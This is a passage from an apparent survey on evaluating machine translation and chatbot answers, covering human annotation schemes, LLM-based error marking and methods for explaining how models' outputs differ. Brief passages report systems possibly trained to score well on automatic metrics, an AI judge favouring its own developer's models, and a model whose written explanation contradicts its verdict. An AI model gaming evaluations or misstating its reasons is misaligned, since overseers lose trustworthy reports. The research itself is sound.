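The 14 language pairs that used ESA in 2025 took about 2,100 hours to annotate, based on the number of annotations and the average time for each. This work produced roughly 106,000 scored segments, with two annotations of each translation.

Tired annotators may also work less carefully. For the two language pairs that used MQM, the organisers limited each document to 12 source sentences because they worried about fatigue. Working very fast may also be a problem. The Ukrainian annotators spent 0.3 seconds per source word, which leaves little time to read the source and the translation and mark errors. However, Kocmi and colleagues found that neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement.

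Zouhar and Kocmi reviewed 82 papers from 2025 on translation models and found that 55 reported no human evaluation. They blame the price of annotators and the difficulty of setting up the software, and developed a tool called Pearmut to make human evaluation easier. In their small test, ten bilingual annotators took an average of 124 seconds per item with Pearmut and 145 seconds with older software, a difference that could be due to chance.

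### Errors are a poor record of merit

Two translations without errors both get a penalty of 0 under MQM, even if one is lively and the other dull. An ESA annotator could score them 98 and 88, but would have no error to mark that explained the difference. This limitation matters more as systems improve. In the 2025 evaluation, for most source segments, at least one system's translation scored 90 or more.

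Fiction had the highest scores in that evaluation, even though an author's voice is hard to translate. For English–Japanese, the best system averaged 98.4 on fiction and 88.9 on news. Kocmi and colleagues offer two explanations. The organisers selected difficult news articles but had too few stories to do the same for fiction. Annotators looking for errors may also give high scores to a correct translation that loses the author's style or is less enjoyable to read.

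Kocmi and colleagues also report an additional study that tried to record the merits of English–Serbian translations as well as their errors. A translation researcher re-annotated 40 documents in nine versions, eight by machines and one by a human translator. She marked passages as "rewards" if they departed from the English wording but kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural in Serbian.

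GemTrans, a system in the middle of the official ranking, had the largest share of rewarded words, at 5.7%. The human translation had about 4.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro around 3.5%, and most other systems about 1% or less. But errors affected 9.6% of GemTrans's words, and many of the errors were grammatical. If the score is the percentage of words without errors plus the percentage of rewarded words, GemTrans gets 100 − 9.6 + 5.7, or about 96. That places it fourth, ahead of GPT-4.1, which was second in the official ranking.

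GemTrans looks mediocre when only errors are counted, but when rewards are included, it seems to often find excellent phrasing and then make grammar mistakes. This gives a developer a much better idea of what to keep and what to fix. The evidence comes from one person's judgement of 40 documents, and another reader might reward different passages. Subtracting errors and adding rewards word for word also assumes that one brilliant word makes up for one wrong word, which is hard to defend.

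The same study found problems with the official Serbian annotations. Annotators left some nonexistent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. When a system used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, annotators sometimes marked every word, but the scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90. At least two systems may therefore have received lower scores than their translations deserved.

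Some researchers are trying to learn more from near-human translations by annotating them in more detail. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) introduces a protocol in which annotators classify errors and score accuracy and fluency separately. The study tested it on the human translation and seven of the best systems from WMT's 2024 English–Russian evaluation. The fluency score can show which of two accurate translations reads better, but annotators still don't mark the phrases that make it better.

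## Automatic evaluators that mark errors in translations

Professionals need a minute or more to mark the errors in a short passage, and they must repeat the work whenever a developer changes the system. Automatic evaluation is much faster, but for a long time it produced only a score. COMET, for example, is a language model trained on human ratings to predict a single number for each translation. In *The Devil is in the Errors*, Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) point out that a developer can't tell from a low number which part of the translation is wrong. Experts' MQM annotations showed where the errors were, but most automatic metrics used only the final scores.

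### From a prompt to marks and a score

Fernandes and colleagues proposed AutoMQM, in which an LLM lists each faulty stretch of a translation with its severity and category, and a program adds up the penalties. The prompt contains the source, the translation, sometimes a reference translation, and an instruction to identify major and minor errors. It also has to include a few translations that experts have annotated, because without them the models' answers were often uninformative or too irregular for a program to read. Results improved with up to four examples and then levelled off.

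GEMBA-MQM, which Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann also introduced in 2023, works much the same way. It needs no reference translation and uses the same three-example prompt for every language pair.

In the museum sentence from the previous section, "On Tuesdays the museum is closed, but the gardens continue open", the source says "Mondays". A good output from either method would be:

- "Tuesdays": major, accuracy/mistranslation
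- "continue open": minor, style/awkward

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, score GEMBA-MQM's output with this formula, which adds a third severity and a lower limit:

score = max(−25, −25 × critical errors − 5 × major errors − minor errors)

The museum sentence gets −6. For its 2026 evaluation, WMT converts marks into a score out of 100 by subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. The same two marks then give 87.5, which is a high score for a translation that would lead people to visit on a Monday, when the museum is closed.

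Other evaluators learn to mark errors from large sets of human annotations. The best known is xCOMET, whose larger version has 10.7 billion parameters. It reads the translation with the source, a reference or both, and labels each piece of a word as correct or as part of an error. Neighbouring pieces labelled as errors form a span. Ideally, it would label "Tuesdays" as major and "continue open" as minor. It also has a "critical" severity, which *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) counts as major when comparing xCOMET's marks with people's. xCOMET predicts a quality score alongside the spans, so, as in ESA, the marks may not account for the whole score.

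An LLM that writes out the faulty words also has to show where they are. "The" occurs twice in the museum sentence, so a mark on "the" would be ambiguous. GemSpanEval, a model from Juraska, Domhan and colleagues' *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), therefore adds neighbouring words until the phrase is unique, such as "the gardens". Asking for character positions instead works badly. When Almaghout and colleagues had four LLMs give both the faulty words and their positions, at least 80% of the positions didn't match the words, so the researchers had to search the text for the words.

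### Comparing marks with a person's

Researchers test an evaluator's marks by comparing them with a person's marks on the same translation. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) calculate F1 by counting matching characters instead of matching marks.

Suppose a person marks "Tuesdays" (8 characters) as major and "continue open" (13 characters) as minor, while an evaluator marks only "On Tuesdays" (11 characters) as major. Eight characters match, so F1 is 2 × 8 / (11 + 21), or 0.5. Characters marked with the wrong severity count as half a match, so if the evaluator had called its error minor, F1 would be 0.25.

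The table shows results for xCOMET, GemSpanEval and AIP, an entry in which OpenAI's reasoning models put tags around the errors. The last column compares a second human annotation with the first. The average includes two language pairs translated from Czech, and all the other texts were translated from English.

| Target language | xCOMET | GemSpanEval | AIP | Second human annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
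| Japanese | 5.9% | 5.9% | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| Chinese | 6.8% | 6.1% | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Ukrainian | 5.7% | 4.1% | 9.0% | 36.9% |
| Icelandic | 28.7% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 38.2% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 78.0% |
| Maasai | 17.3% | 35.4% | 28.3% | 93.4% |
| Average of 14 language pairs | 11.9% | 13.0% | 11.7% | 40.0% |

Lavie and colleagues give the human average as 47%, but their figures for the 14 pairs average 40%. By either figure, the second person agreed with the first much more than any program did.

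Part of the gap comes from translations that were wrong throughout. Annotators often marked an entire Maasai translation as an error. Two people who both mark everything agree on every character, so F1 could reach 93% for Maasai even though the annotators' scores had a correlation of only 0.17. Many translations into Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian were in the wrong language, variety or script. Without these four target languages, the human average falls to 27%, and the best automatic average is 11%. For Japanese and Chinese, AIP's marks matched one professional's almost as well as another professional's did, but neither AIP nor the second professional would give a developer a dependable list of errors.

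The programs also made different kinds of mistakes. On average, 28% of the characters GemSpanEval marked matched a person's marks, but it found only 11% of what the person had marked. AIP found 20% of what the person had marked, but only 10% of the characters it marked matched, even though it was prompted to mark only errors it was confident about.

These figures pool all the characters in a language pair, so long marks count most. If F1 is calculated for each translation and then averaged, AIP leads with 30%, while GemSpanEval, at 14%, falls behind both versions of xCOMET. The two calculations therefore rank AIP and GemSpanEval in opposite orders.

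For 2026, WMT changed the measure so that long marks no longer dominate. It pairs each of the evaluator's marks with at most one human mark, measures the overlap within each pair, and gives minor errors a quarter of the weight of major ones. In the museum example, 8 of the evaluator's 11 marked characters match, so precision is 0.73. The evaluator found all of the major error and missed the minor one, so recall is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. F1 rises from 0.5 to 0.76, which seems fairer because the evaluator found the major error.

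### Good scores from wrong marks

An evaluator can rank translation systems well while marking the wrong words, because the usual formula uses only the number and severity of errors. If an evaluator wrongly marked "museum" as a major error and "gardens" as a minor one, the museum sentence would still get −6, so comparing only the scores would show perfect agreement with a human annotator.

An evaluator can match experts' error marks more closely and still be worse at ranking translation systems. Lu and colleagues ran GEMBA-MQM with eight open models on 106,758 translated segments. With Mixtral 8x22B, it put 87.2% of pairs of systems in the same order as experts did, but experts had marked only 9.9% of the words it marked. With Tower 13B, a model trained for translation tasks, experts had marked 21.2% of the words it marked, but it put only 83.6% of the pairs in the same order as they did.

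An automatic evaluator probably marks more errors in a bad translation, even if it marks the wrong words, so the number of marks can still indicate quality.

Another cause is that the models mark too many words per error. In the AutoMQM experiments, the larger model, PaLM-2 Unicorn, marked about five words per error, while people marked about two. The models found more than half of the words in major errors, but also marked many correct words around them. The extra words hardly affect the score, because the penalty for an error doesn't depend on its length. A developer could also still use the marks as hints about where to look.

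### LLMs and professional annotators

In October 2026, Almaghout and colleagues compared professionals with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models (Qwen3.5-397B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B). The models received adapted versions of the human annotators' guidelines. The table compares the LLMs' F1 with the earlier figures for people. Any overlap between two marks again counts as a match.

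| What had to match | WMT 2023, two people | WMT 2023, LLM and person | WMT 2025, two people | WMT 2025, LLM and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Major error | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.32 | 0.21–0.22 |
| Minor error | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.16 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 | – | – |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 | – | – |

In the 2023 MQM data, the best LLMs came close to people at finding mistranslations and major errors. They were much worse at finding minor errors, which are often the only difference between two good systems. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which used 2,854 translations from WMT's 2024 evaluation, also found that people's marks agreed better with one another than with the LLMs' marks.

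LLMs did better on scores. On web texts in 70 language pairs, with scores calculated from MQM marks, Gemini agreed with people significantly more than people agreed with each other in 25 pairs and significantly less in seven. The other 38 pairs showed no significant difference. These results don't establish that Gemini is on par with people. Of the 25 pairs where it did better, 20 didn't include English, and human annotators agreed particularly poorly on such pairs. No pair had more than 200 segments, so real differences in the other 38 could have gone undetected.

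On the ESA scores from 2025, Gemini did better than a second person in eight of 44 combinations of language pair and type of text, and worse in 20. The other three models did worse than the person in 23 to 32. Agreement was nearly always below the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, both between people and with the LLMs, so an LLM that matched a person in those cases was as unreliable as the person.

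On Egyptian Arabic, however, people agreed closely and the LLMs were clearly wrong. Their instructions were to give 0 to a translation in the wrong language variety, but the LLMs gave high scores to accurate translations into Modern Standard Arabic. An evaluator that checks only meaning will miss that the variety is wrong, which is the first thing the customer would notice.

LLMs can also help find bad human annotations. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, Gemini agreed much better with one round of human annotation than with the other. Organisers can use this difference to decide where to look for errors, though it doesn't prove which round is faulty.

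### A few decisive lines in a film

Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, tested evaluators on passages where a fluent, literal translation can fail. They used 71 famous lines from five Soviet comedies, chosen by an audience poll. Russian speakers still quote these lines as jokes. Current models translated each film's subtitles under six conditions, ranging from no help to approved translations of the famous lines. In some of the conditions in between, the models received a list of the lines, either alone or with a short analysis of what makes each one work.

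One of the researchers, a former professional translator, marked errors in the translated lines without knowing which condition had produced each line. The table shows the average rank correlation between her ranking of the six conditions and each evaluator's ranking. Neither xCOMET nor CometKiwi, a related metric that gives only a score, used reference translations.

| Evaluator | Text evaluated | GPT-6 Sol's translations | Claude Opus 5.5's translations |
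|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | Whole film | −0.30 | 0.13 |
| xCOMET | Famous lines | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| CometKiwi | Famous lines | −0.67 | −0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Whole film | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with references and analyses | Famous lines | 0.80 | 0.73 |

A few dozen lines hardly affect the average over a whole film. But xCOMET and CometKiwi also failed when they scored only those lines, because they gave higher scores to translations that stayed close to the Russian wording. Sonnet did well once it had the lines, an approved translation of each and the analysis. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these helped.

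The correlations are high partly because one condition gave the translator the approved translations. Without that condition, they fall to 0.67 and 0.52. The human evaluator had also approved the references and analyses herself, so she and Sonnet were applying the same standard. They still disagreed about one film translated by GPT-5.2, an older model. Among the conditions without approved translations, Sonnet ranked the one with analyses best, while she ranked it worst. The analysis had led GPT-5.2 to turn a sarcastic remark into a direct insult.

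An evaluator's stated reasons may not explain its verdict. In a line from *The Diamond Arm*, a character mockingly calls a man with a bandaged eye "Kutuzov", after a Russian commander who was blind in one eye. Opus changed the name to "Nelson" for English viewers, and Sonnet's written explanation called this a legitimate substitution. But when two translations differed only in the name, Sonnet gave a major error only to the one with "Nelson". Unless this was chance variation between runs, the name affected the severity rating, which contradicts Sonnet's explanation.

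### Keeping an error only if correcting it helps

Lu and colleagues devised a way to check an evaluator's marks without a human annotator. Their method, MQM-APE, adds automatic post-editing to GEMBA-MQM. The same LLM does three jobs:

1. It lists the errors in the translation, as in GEMBA-MQM.
2. For each error separately, it writes a version of the translation with that error corrected.
3. It compares each corrected version with the original, in both orders to limit position bias.

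A program discards every error whose correction doesn't improve the translation, and calculates the score from the errors that remain. In the paper's example, the evaluator marks "Jerry" as a mistranslation in "Jerry went to the bookstore". The editor changes the name to "Mike", and the error counts only if the model picks the new sentence as the better translation.

The check improved agreement with experts' scores on single segments for all eight models, while discarding errors at random made it worse, so the gain didn't come just from marking fewer errors. But the share of marked words that experts had also marked rose by only 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, to at most 21.4%. The check can't add errors that the first step missed, and it roughly triples the text the model generates.

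Using one model for all three steps is also a weakness. If it mistranslates "segundas-feiras" as "Saturdays", it will mark the correct "Mondays" as an error, change it to "Saturdays" and approve the change. Using CometKiwi for the last step instead worked about as well, and it at least makes the comparison independent of the model that proposed the error.

Lu and colleagues report that the corrected translations scored better than the originals on two automatic metrics, but the comparison included only corrections that had passed the check. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, a baseline without such a filter gave xCOMET's assessment to Gemma 3 27B and had it correct the translation. On average, these corrections produced no improvement, according to a COMET metric.

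A successful correction is better evidence than a mark alone on the third question, whether a difference is a fault or a merit, because someone can read both versions and decide whether the change helped. But the answer still depends on the standard they use. An evaluator that prefers literal translations would approve changing "Nelson" back to "Kutuzov", even though the human evaluator considered "Nelson" an effective solution.

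Automatic evaluators only partly answer the second question, which difference changed the verdict. With AutoMQM, as with human MQM, the marks fully explain the score, but they don't explain why the model marked those words, and the "Nelson" case suggests that a model's own explanation may be wrong. MQM-APE explains a little more because it shows that a corrected version changes the model's preference, although the editor may have changed more than the marked error.

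Neither method explains why a person preferred one system's translation to another's. Correcting "Tuesdays" would improve the museum sentence, but a reader might have rejected it for "continue open" and never noticed the wrong day. Automatic correction would make it easier to test which error mattered to readers, by supplying edited versions to show them.

### Saving annotators' time

Even unreliable marks can save work if a person checks them. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which ESA annotators who saw automatic marks recorded 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 without them. Skipping segments in which the program marked no errors cut the annotation budget by 24%. In another experiment, annotators who revised automatic MQM marks worked up to 12% faster than those who started without marks, and found errors they would otherwise have missed.

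Skipping segments is riskier than showing annotators automatic marks, because nobody will see an error the program missed. In the 2025 data, the LLMs tested by Almaghout and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.05 to 0.37 when identifying error-free segments, compared with 0.47 between people. WMT made detecting such segments a separate task in 2026. When annotators see automatic marks, they may accept doubtful ones that they wouldn't have made themselves. An increase from 0.5 to 1.6 marks doesn't by itself show that the extra marks are correct.

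Automatic scores can also decide which systems people evaluate. In 2025, WMT's automatic ranking let systems that had written in the wrong language variety through to human evaluation, because it detected no serious problem. It could also have favoured systems trained to score well on automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have been trained this way, several COMET-based metrics agreed better with people's rankings of the remaining systems.

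Automatic scores are safer for choosing which texts people annotate, as WMT did when it kept only the texts that the systems had translated most differently. A poor choice wastes some of the annotators' time, but people still judge every translation that counts towards the result.

Zamaraeva and colleagues instead had people decide what each famous line had to achieve and evaluate a small sample of translations, and had Sonnet score the rest. They needed the sample to choose the evaluator as well as to check it. Given the same references and analyses, GPT-5-mini never penalised a lottery slogan for losing its rhyme, which both Sonnet and the human evaluator counted as an error.

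## Methods for describing how two models' answers differ

Error marks show what is wrong with individual outputs. A developer with marks on a thousand sentences from each of two systems still has to work out what the systems do differently. Translation researchers were building software to do this long before chatbots became common, and several groups now use language models to do it for open-ended answers.

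### Comparing two translation systems

MT-ComparEval, from 2015, is one of many viewers for comparing several systems' translations of the same sentence. A developer using one can quickly see that one system wrote "Mondays" in the museum sentence and the other wrote "Tuesdays", but not whether this was an isolated mistake or a recurring one. Reading more examples takes time, and Neubig, Dou and colleagues (2019) warn in *compare-mt* that people may simply confirm what they already believed.

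The paper's own tool, also called compare-mt, starts with the whole test set. The user supplies reference translations and two systems' outputs, and receives a report with scores, charts and examples. The table shows part of a report on two Slovak-to-English systems. One was neural, and the other used the older phrase-based method, which assembles a translation from short stored phrases.

| Part of the report | Phrase-based system | Neural system |
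|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 22.4 | 24.0 |
| Length compared with the reference | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| Words it translated better | Rare words, base forms of verbs | Very common words, conjugated verbs |
| Sentences it translated better | Very long | Very short |
| A word it got right more often | "phantom" (34 times against 1) | "hemisphere" (5 times against 0) |

To find the words in the last row, the program counts how often each system's output matches the reference on a word or phrase. If the counts are m₁ and m₂, it calculates

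p = (m₁ + α) / (m₁ + m₂ + 2α)

A value near 1 means that the phrase is typical of the first system's successes, and a value near 0 means that it is typical of the second's. The constant α keeps very rare phrases from dominating the list. With α = 1, "phantom" gets 35/37, or 0.95, and "hemisphere" gets 1/7, or 0.14. The researchers looked up "hemisphere" and found that the phrase-based system had been writing "hemispher", a misspelling it had learned from a mistake in matching Slovak words to English ones. The report also lists the sentences on which the systems' scores differ most. In one, the neural system turned "Beth Israel's in Boston" into "Beat Isaill is in Boston".

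A developer who saw only the BLEU scores would know that the neural system was better, but not that it had trouble with names. The compare-mt tool describes how the translations differ, and the reference translation gives some evidence of which system is wrong. Neither shows which translation readers preferred. The Lisbon answers have no reference, so a program could count the words that each model uses more often, but it couldn't tell which model was right.

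Each test suite covers one known difficulty. WMT (2026) invites anyone to submit source texts built around a particular problem, along with their own way of evaluating the translations. The organisers add these texts to the general test set, collect translations from all the participating systems, and return each suite's translations to its author for analysis. For instance, the Portuguese name for Monday contains the word for "second", which could mislead a system. A hypothetical suite of 200 sentences about weekdays might show that one system gets 198 right and another 150. This weakness would not change an average score much, because weekdays are rare in ordinary text.

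A test suite shows how systems differ on one point and, because its author defines the correct answer, which systems are wrong. But it can only find problems that someone thought to test for. Since 2026, authors have been able to use LLMs to write and evaluate suites, which makes it easier to test for more problems.

### Win rates by type of prompt

With chat models, the simplest way to go beyond an overall win rate is to calculate separate win rates for different kinds of prompt. Kreutzer and colleagues had GPT-4o compare Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages. On average, Aya's win rate was 49 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the gap ranged from 93 points in Aya's favour in Hebrew to 21 points in Qwen's favour in English.

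A breakdown of the results for English, German, French and Chinese showed that Aya did better on short prompts and Qwen on long ones. Aya also won on prompts about food and music, while Qwen had a clear lead on mathematics, machine learning and puzzles.

The average and the breakdown cover different sets of languages, so part of the contrast may come from the four languages chosen. The two patterns may also be the same pattern if puzzles tend to have longer prompts than questions about food. To test whether length itself matters, a researcher could write short and long versions of the same request and see whether the winner changes.

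Strictly speaking, this method answers none of the three questions of explanation. It shows Aya's developers where Qwen wins, and therefore which answers to read first, but not whether Aya's answers to puzzles contain wrong arithmetic, skip steps or are merely hard to read.

### Counting the facts in two answers

In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) compared the contents of answers from Search Arena, where competing models search the web before answering. A "nugget" is a single fact that a good answer should contain, and the researchers expected users to prefer the answer with more nuggets. Of about 7,000 battles, they kept the 5,103 in which the user asked only one question, because a vote on a longer chat doesn't show which reply decided it.

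The procedure is fully automatic:

1. A program downloads the web pages that the two models found, cuts the text into passages of ten sentences, and picks the 50 passages most relevant to the question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads these passages and both answers, and lists the facts that matter for the question, about 12 or 13 on average.
3. In a separate pass, it labels each fact "vital" or "okay".
4. It checks whether each answer supports each fact fully, partly or not at all.
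5. A program gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 for how many of the facts it supports, and declares a tie if the two scores are within 0.07 of each other.

For the Lisbon prompt, the list might include the castle in Alfama, Belém Tower, the custard tart and the tram. Answer B contains more of these than A, so it would win, as it did with the user. The list could also include the false statement that Belém Tower is on the Douro, because the list is drawn partly from the answers and no step checks whether each fact is true.

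Users chose a winner in 3,475 battles. The table compares their choices with the nugget scores and with GPT-4.1's choices as an ordinary LLM judge.

| Result | Nugget scores | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner as the user | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| Opposite winner | 23.5% | 31.7% |
| Tie | 22.9% | 2.2% |

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point out that the nugget scores contradict users' votes less often than the judge's verdicts do. This is mainly because the nugget scores produce more ties. In the battles where each method named a winner, the nugget scores matched the user's vote 70% of the time and the judge's verdicts 68%. Counting facts therefore predicts votes about as well as asking GPT-4.1 for a verdict, provided that a tie is an acceptable answer. It also gives developers a list of facts to check an answer against. If a vital fact is missing, they can check whether the search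 failed to find it or the model left it out.

The researchers looked for patterns in the battles where the user voted against the model with the higher nugget score. This happened in 19% of battles with ambiguous questions, 18% of those with many-sided questions, and 15% of those with questions that needed a lot of knowledge. In one battle, the prompt was just "Potatoes". The answer about the history and nutritional value of potatoes had the higher nugget score, but the user preferred the one about varieties and ways to cook them. The example makes it plausible that ambiguity causes disagreement, but the percentages are weak evidence. Only 196 questions counted as ambiguous, so chance could explain a gap of four points. Chance could also explain most of the differences between languages, where the rate of disagreement ranged from 13% for French to 20% for German.

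Agreement with users hardly changed when the facts came only from the two answers instead of also from web pages. This makes the method easier to apply, but it also suggests that the scores mostly reflect how much information each answer contains, and the study doesn't separate the amount of information from the answer's length.

Nugget scores describe well how answers differ in content, and they record which omissions GPT-4.1 considers faults. It is still unknown whether the missing facts decided the vote, because the scores were only correlated with it. A direct test would compare two versions of the winning answer, one with a fact removed and one with a less important passage of the same length removed, and measure how many votes each loses.

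### Having a model name the differences

A list of facts can't describe differences in tone or layout. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to look for whatever distinguishes two models' answers. The researchers wanted to know what users liked about Llama 3 70B, which ranked about as high on Chatbot Arena as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus despite doing worse on traditional benchmarks.

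Their program gives GPT-4o small batches of prompts with both models' answers and prompts it to list differences that a person could easily recognise, each as a scale, such as from "formal" to "friendly". Two cheaper models then serve as judges and compare every pair of answers on each scale, in both orders. The program drops a scale if the judges agree too little (a kappa below 0.2) or if the two models' answers hardly differ on it. It uses the remaining scales to predict which model wrote which answer, then gives GPT-4o the pairs it predicted wrongly to find differences that are not yet on the list. Finally, it fits a formula that predicts the users' votes from the scales, much like a regression on hand-picked features.

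Llama was friendlier and funnier than its rivals, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics. Together, ten such traits identified which model wrote an answer 80% of the time but predicted the vote only 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A baseline list of ten general traits written by GPT-4o predicted votes equally well (61%) but was worse at identifying the model (72%). The search therefore found traits specific to Llama, but they explained the votes no better than the general traits did.

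Humour and emotion were associated with more votes on writing prompts but fewer on scientific and technical prompts, where careful reasoning mattered most.

Dunlap and colleagues compared the program's findings with those of 200 annotators who, in an earlier study, had described how ChatGPT's answers differed from people's answers to the same questions. The program found most of the differences they described, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes invented facts and that it kept to the literal question. Inventing facts is probably the most serious fault the annotators described. A model that reads answers without checking their facts detects tone more easily than errors.

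VibeCheck is therefore mainly a method for describing how answers differ. Dunlap and colleagues say that a trait such as "engaging" may predict votes only because accurate answers also seem more engaging, and that a second run can produce different traits.

### Principles that reproduce the votes

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from people's votes instead of from two particular models. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (a "constitution"), and a model judges answers by it. The inverse method takes the votes and looks for a short list of principles that would lead a model to make the same choices.

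First, an LLM receives two answers and the vote, and generates principles that could explain the vote, such as "select the more polite output". It does this separately for every pair, so many principles are nearly the same, and a program groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. The LLM then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs and records which answer the principle would select, or that it isn't relevant. The program discards principles that seldom apply or that contradict the votes more often than they match them, and the best remaining principles form the constitution.

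The researchers tested the method on small sets of choices they had made from known rules, such as "prefer cats over dogs". The constitutions it produced often came close to those rules.

Real votes are harder to use as a test because GPT-4o's choices match most of them without any constitution. The researchers therefore reversed the votes in a set from AlpacaEval. Without a constitution, GPT-4o's choices matched only 27% of the reversed votes. With a constitution derived from 65 of them, its choices matched 66% of a separate set. When the researchers used 324 votes to derive the constitution, the figures were 34% without it and 61% with it. The principles must contain information about the votes, though they leave more than a third unexplained.

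In another test, they applied individual principles to 5,115 votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Principle: choose the answer that... | Battles where it applied | Agreement with the vote there |
|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 97.1% | 57.1% |
| has a numbered list | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| emphasises neutrality over information | 10.2% | 40.8% |
| is overly general and vague | 9.6% | 26.8% |

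The wording of the first principle makes users look foolish, but the votes don't support it over a kinder wording such as "Choose the more complete answer", which would favour many of the same answers. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may fit the same votes equally well, and that they can't show whether voters used any of them.

A constitution therefore lists possible reasons for the votes. Whether it presents a difference as a fault or a merit depends on words like "overly", which come from the LLM that wrote the principle. *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit from 2025, also looks for reasons behind votes, but it uses fixed personality traits. Gemini 2.5 Flash labels the traits in pairs of answers, and a program then measures which traits the votes on Chatbot Arena and in two other collections encourage.

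### Features learned from pairs of answers

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used the language model only to name what the search had found. Their method has three steps.

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. The network does not use the votes at this stage.

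Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. A second model uses this description to label 300 other pairs. If the labels don't match the feature's values, the description is dropped from the analysis.

Only then does a regression estimate how each feature is related to the votes when the difference in length stays the same.

Movva and colleagues call the features on which answers differ "measurable preferences" and the ones that predict votes "expressed preferences". The distinction is useful because votes can't reveal a preference about something on which the answers never differ. In the PRISM dataset, 21 models answered questions about contentious topics, and the features mostly concerned style and whether a model would take a position. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote several answers meant to reflect different values, and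 the features concerned content, such as sustainability or practical advice.

The researchers studied seven collections of votes, including Chatbot Arena's. They removed questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. On Chatbot Arena, 22 features had a reliable description, and seven of those predicted votes. Heavy formatting was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, and refusing the request was associated with a win rate 31 points lower.

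AUC measures how well a method predicts votes, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. On Chatbot Arena, the features reached 0.700, close to the 0.716 of a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict votes without giving reasons. Across five of the collections, including Chatbot Arena's, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The gap was widest for a collection of votes on helpful and harmless answers, where the features reached 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so a few simple features don't describe every set of votes well.

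Some people in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. Another model matched 60.4% of 5,000 explanations to at least one of the features active in the pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This shows that the features resemble the reasons people give, though those reasons may be incomplete.

The method found 43 features out of 50 that predicted votes when length was held constant, while Inverse Constitutional AI found 28. Its constitutions contained broader principles, and on Chatbot Arena they did not include voters' dislike of refusals.

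A correct description of how answers differ can still suggest the wrong cause. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Hostility to environmentalism was an unlikely reason, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that these answers did worse because they raised sustainability where it was irrelevant. One answer to a question about building a website began with the environmental impact of web hosting. The method could not detect this irrelevance because it compares answers without the prompt.

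The votes on refusals show how little can be inferred from votes about an answer's faults and merits. Users voted against refusals, often in favour of sexual or harmful text, but Movva and colleagues regarded many of those refusals as correct. They reversed the votes in the 1,000 battles where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. When they recalculated the ratings with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by 50 points or more.

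### Judges, model pairs and editable descriptions

Three studies from 2026 extend this work. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the same kind of autoencoder to the verdicts of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers that people had also judged. All three judges favoured answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes, whereas people slightly preferred flexibility and openness to uncertainty. GPT-5.1 also chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose such an answer and people didn't, the feature that separates fulfilling a harmful or inappropriate request from refusing it was active for the OpenAI answer. Wedgwood and colleagues think this probably explains some of the gap, so some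 of the apparent self-preference may come from how the answers handle such requests.

The study also found that the more readable features were worse at predicting the judges' verdicts. The autoencoder produced 18 features with reliable descriptions, but they predicted the verdicts with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.66. Features from a network trained on the verdicts reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of the 32 had a reliable description. Much of what drives a judge's verdict apparently can't be described in a short phrase, at least with current methods.

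Comparing two models may not require an autoencoder. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares an autoencoder with a method closer to VibeCheck, using both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the second method, an LLM lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the LLM summarises each group in one statement about how the models differ. Neither method uses votes, so both describe only what differs.

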